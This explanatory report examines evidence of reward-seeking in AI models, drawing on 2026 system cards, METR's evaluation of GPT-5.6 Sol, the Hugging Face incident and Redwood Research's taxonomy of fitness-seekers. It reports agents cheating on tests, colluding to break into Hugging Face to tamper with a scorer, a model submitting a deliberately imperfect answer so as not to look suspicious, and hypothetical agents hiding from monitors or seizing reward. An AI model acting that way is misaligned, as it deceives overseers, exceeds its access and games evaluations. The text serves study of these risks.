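Højmark and colleagues draw on several of Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the documents in which AI companies publish test results for new models. Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.8 during training with a monitor that reads a network's internal activity. The monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled episodes, even though the prompts didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. A developer who read only the written reasoning would have missed these cases.

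A model can be aware of its grader without seeking reward, just as a student can know how an examiner marks and still write what they believe. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) includes a test in which a user claims to be one of the model's graders. The scoring instructions distinguish between mentioning the grader, giving the grader as a reason to answer, and suspecting a test. Only giving the grader as a reason is direct evidence of reward-seeking.

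In another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, internal activity differed between environments that were easier and harder to exploit, and this difference grew during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward, so the representation must have affected its behaviour. But we can't tell whether the model wanted approval or was using information about the grader to work out what the task required.

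On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. In some transcripts, they must therefore have taken such actions without writing about a grader.

### Cheating in METR's tests

In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its *time horizon*. This is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent setup. In one task the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores such cases.

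| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measure of the model's ability. Leaving out the attempts in which the model cheated removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle estimate is so uncertain.

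These figures are strong evidence that a capable model often hacks its tests, but weak evidence about why, because a model that habitually looks for answers in unprotected files would do the same as one that wanted a high score. METR focused on the model's capabilities rather than its alignment, and notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

### The Hugging Face incident

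An incident in July 2026 provides better evidence about motive. OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour, and reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep the agents separate, but about 1,200 of them were exchanging messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

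METR researcher Ajeya Cotra writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that she had expected agents to be trying to steal the answers to their tasks, but they had already found a general way to work out the answers by cheating. They mistakenly believed that the automatic scorer would fail them if it detected their method. In a summary of the full investigation, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it.

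The agents already had the answers, so a simple habit of looking for answers doesn't explain their behaviour well. They were reasoning about how the scorer would judge them and trying to change the judgement, much as the theory of seizing reward predicts. They rarely seemed to want to deceive people, although some of the methods they developed could have misled people too.

The investigators relied on the agents' written reasoning, which may not reveal everything that influenced them, and on data from a single week. The scorer was also part of a test, so the agents were trying to pass that test, whose result may not have affected their training. This fits the broad definition of reward-seeking, but it doesn't show that they would have tried to control a reward signal for its own sake.

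Cotra also found that some agents risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn how the scorer worked, and that several ended their runs early as a result. An agent that wanted only its own score wouldn't do that, but one that treated the results of all the runs as a shared score might. If giving up a 50 per cent chance of passing raised the chances of 100 other agents by one percentage point each, the group would, on average, gain one pass and lose half a pass. The agents may instead have learned to help other agents, or have responded to pressure from them.

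### Other aims that training would favour

The incident shows why "wants reward" may be too simple a description. Redwood Research describes three main kinds of agent in the family it calls *fitness-seekers*.

A *reward-on-the-episode seeker* pursues a high reward for the current episode, meaning all the actions that share a reward. A *return-on-the-action seeker* pursues a high return for the single action it is taking. In the usual training of language models, one reward at the end of an episode reinforces every action in it equally. The two agents then behave identically, so training can't favour one over the other. A *deployment influence seeker* aims to be the system that developers choose to use, and seeks reward only when that helps it get chosen.

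Redwood proposes *honest tests* to tell some of these agents apart. Developers would give an agent real control over its own reward inside an isolated system and tell it the truth about the arrangement. The table shows what each kind of agent would do in an idealised case.

| What the agent wants | If it believes the honest test | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on the episode | Takes the maximum reward and so reveals itself | May seize power if it thinks the episode is long enough |
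| Return on the action | Takes the maximum reward | Can hardly seize power with one action, but its actions may cooperate |
| Influence in deployment | Behaves well so that developers keep it | May stay hidden until nobody can remove it |

The agents might also differ as monitors. If developers used a copy of an agent to monitor the original for misbehaviour, a reward-on-the-episode seeker would usually report what it saw, because reporting would earn it reward. An influence seeker might not report misbehaviour, because a report could lead developers to withdraw both copies.

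An honest test only works if the agent believes it, and an agent has good reason to suspect that developers will intervene as soon as it misbehaves. If they then train it to behave well in such tests, it may learn to distrust the tests. Redwood's larger concern is that removing every agent that visibly seeks reward will leave those that are better at hiding it. METR has a similar worry about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR is somewhat reassured that the model's cheating was so easy to see, and would be more concerned if later models showed far less cheating, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

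Redwood also suggests using MONA to favour return-on-the-action seekers. MONA gives each action its own approval, so an agent that cares only about the present action does better than one that cares about the whole episode. After training, developers could set the approval to zero, so that every action again served the final reward. The agent should then be as useful as before, but have less reason to join a plan that spans many actions. However, MONA might also produce an agent with various other motives. Redwood is also not confident that cooperation between actions would be difficult, because an agent that gained control of the reward through some actions could easily use it to reward the others that helped.

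### Planning for reward beyond the present grader

The theoretical reward maximiser differs from most of these agents because it counts rewards from all future episodes. Suppose an honest test offers an agent 100 units of reward at once, after which the developers retire it. If it declines, it earns 1 unit in this episode and every later one. An agent that cares only about the current episode accepts, since 100 is more than 1. A long-term maximiser compares 100 with 1/(1 − γ), where γ is now the discount per episode, and declines if γ is above 0.99. A patient reward maximiser would therefore pass the test, as an influence seeker would, and passing would not show that it was indifferent to reward.

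In the contrastive experiments, the tasks were short and pleasing the grader never meant giving up a larger reward later. An agent could therefore have followed the grader whether it cared about the present episode, planned over many episodes or wanted influence. A new version of the experiment might distinguish these motives. One copy of the model could learn that a low score now leads to much more reward in later training, and another that a low score makes no difference to later reward. If the first copy deliberately scored lower than the second, that would be evidence of planning across episodes.

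Some other evidence shows models considering more than the immediate score. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately imperfect solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model could have done this without having a goal beyond the task. If the imperfect solution earned 90 per cent of the marks, it would have a higher expected score than a perfect one that added more than a 10 per cent risk of disqualification.

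The Hugging Face agents spent days working on misleading the scorer, which is hard to explain with any single one-step motive, but they were still trying to pass the tests in front of them. Some ended their own runs, giving up their scores to help other agents, and there is no sign in the published findings that they expected more reward later.

Ordinary training also gives a model little reason to sacrifice reward in one episode for reward in another, because each episode's reward reinforces only the actions within it. But training can favour planning within an episode, so the episode's length matters. An agent rewarded after writing one program has little time to gain power first. If it regards months of deployment as one episode, taking control of the reward may become its best plan. Redwood adds that a released agent may keep acting as if it were in training, even when the evidence suggests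 otherwise, because agents that did so would have scored better in training whenever the evidence wrongly suggested they had been released. The agent's view of when its episode ends could then matter more than the developers' view.
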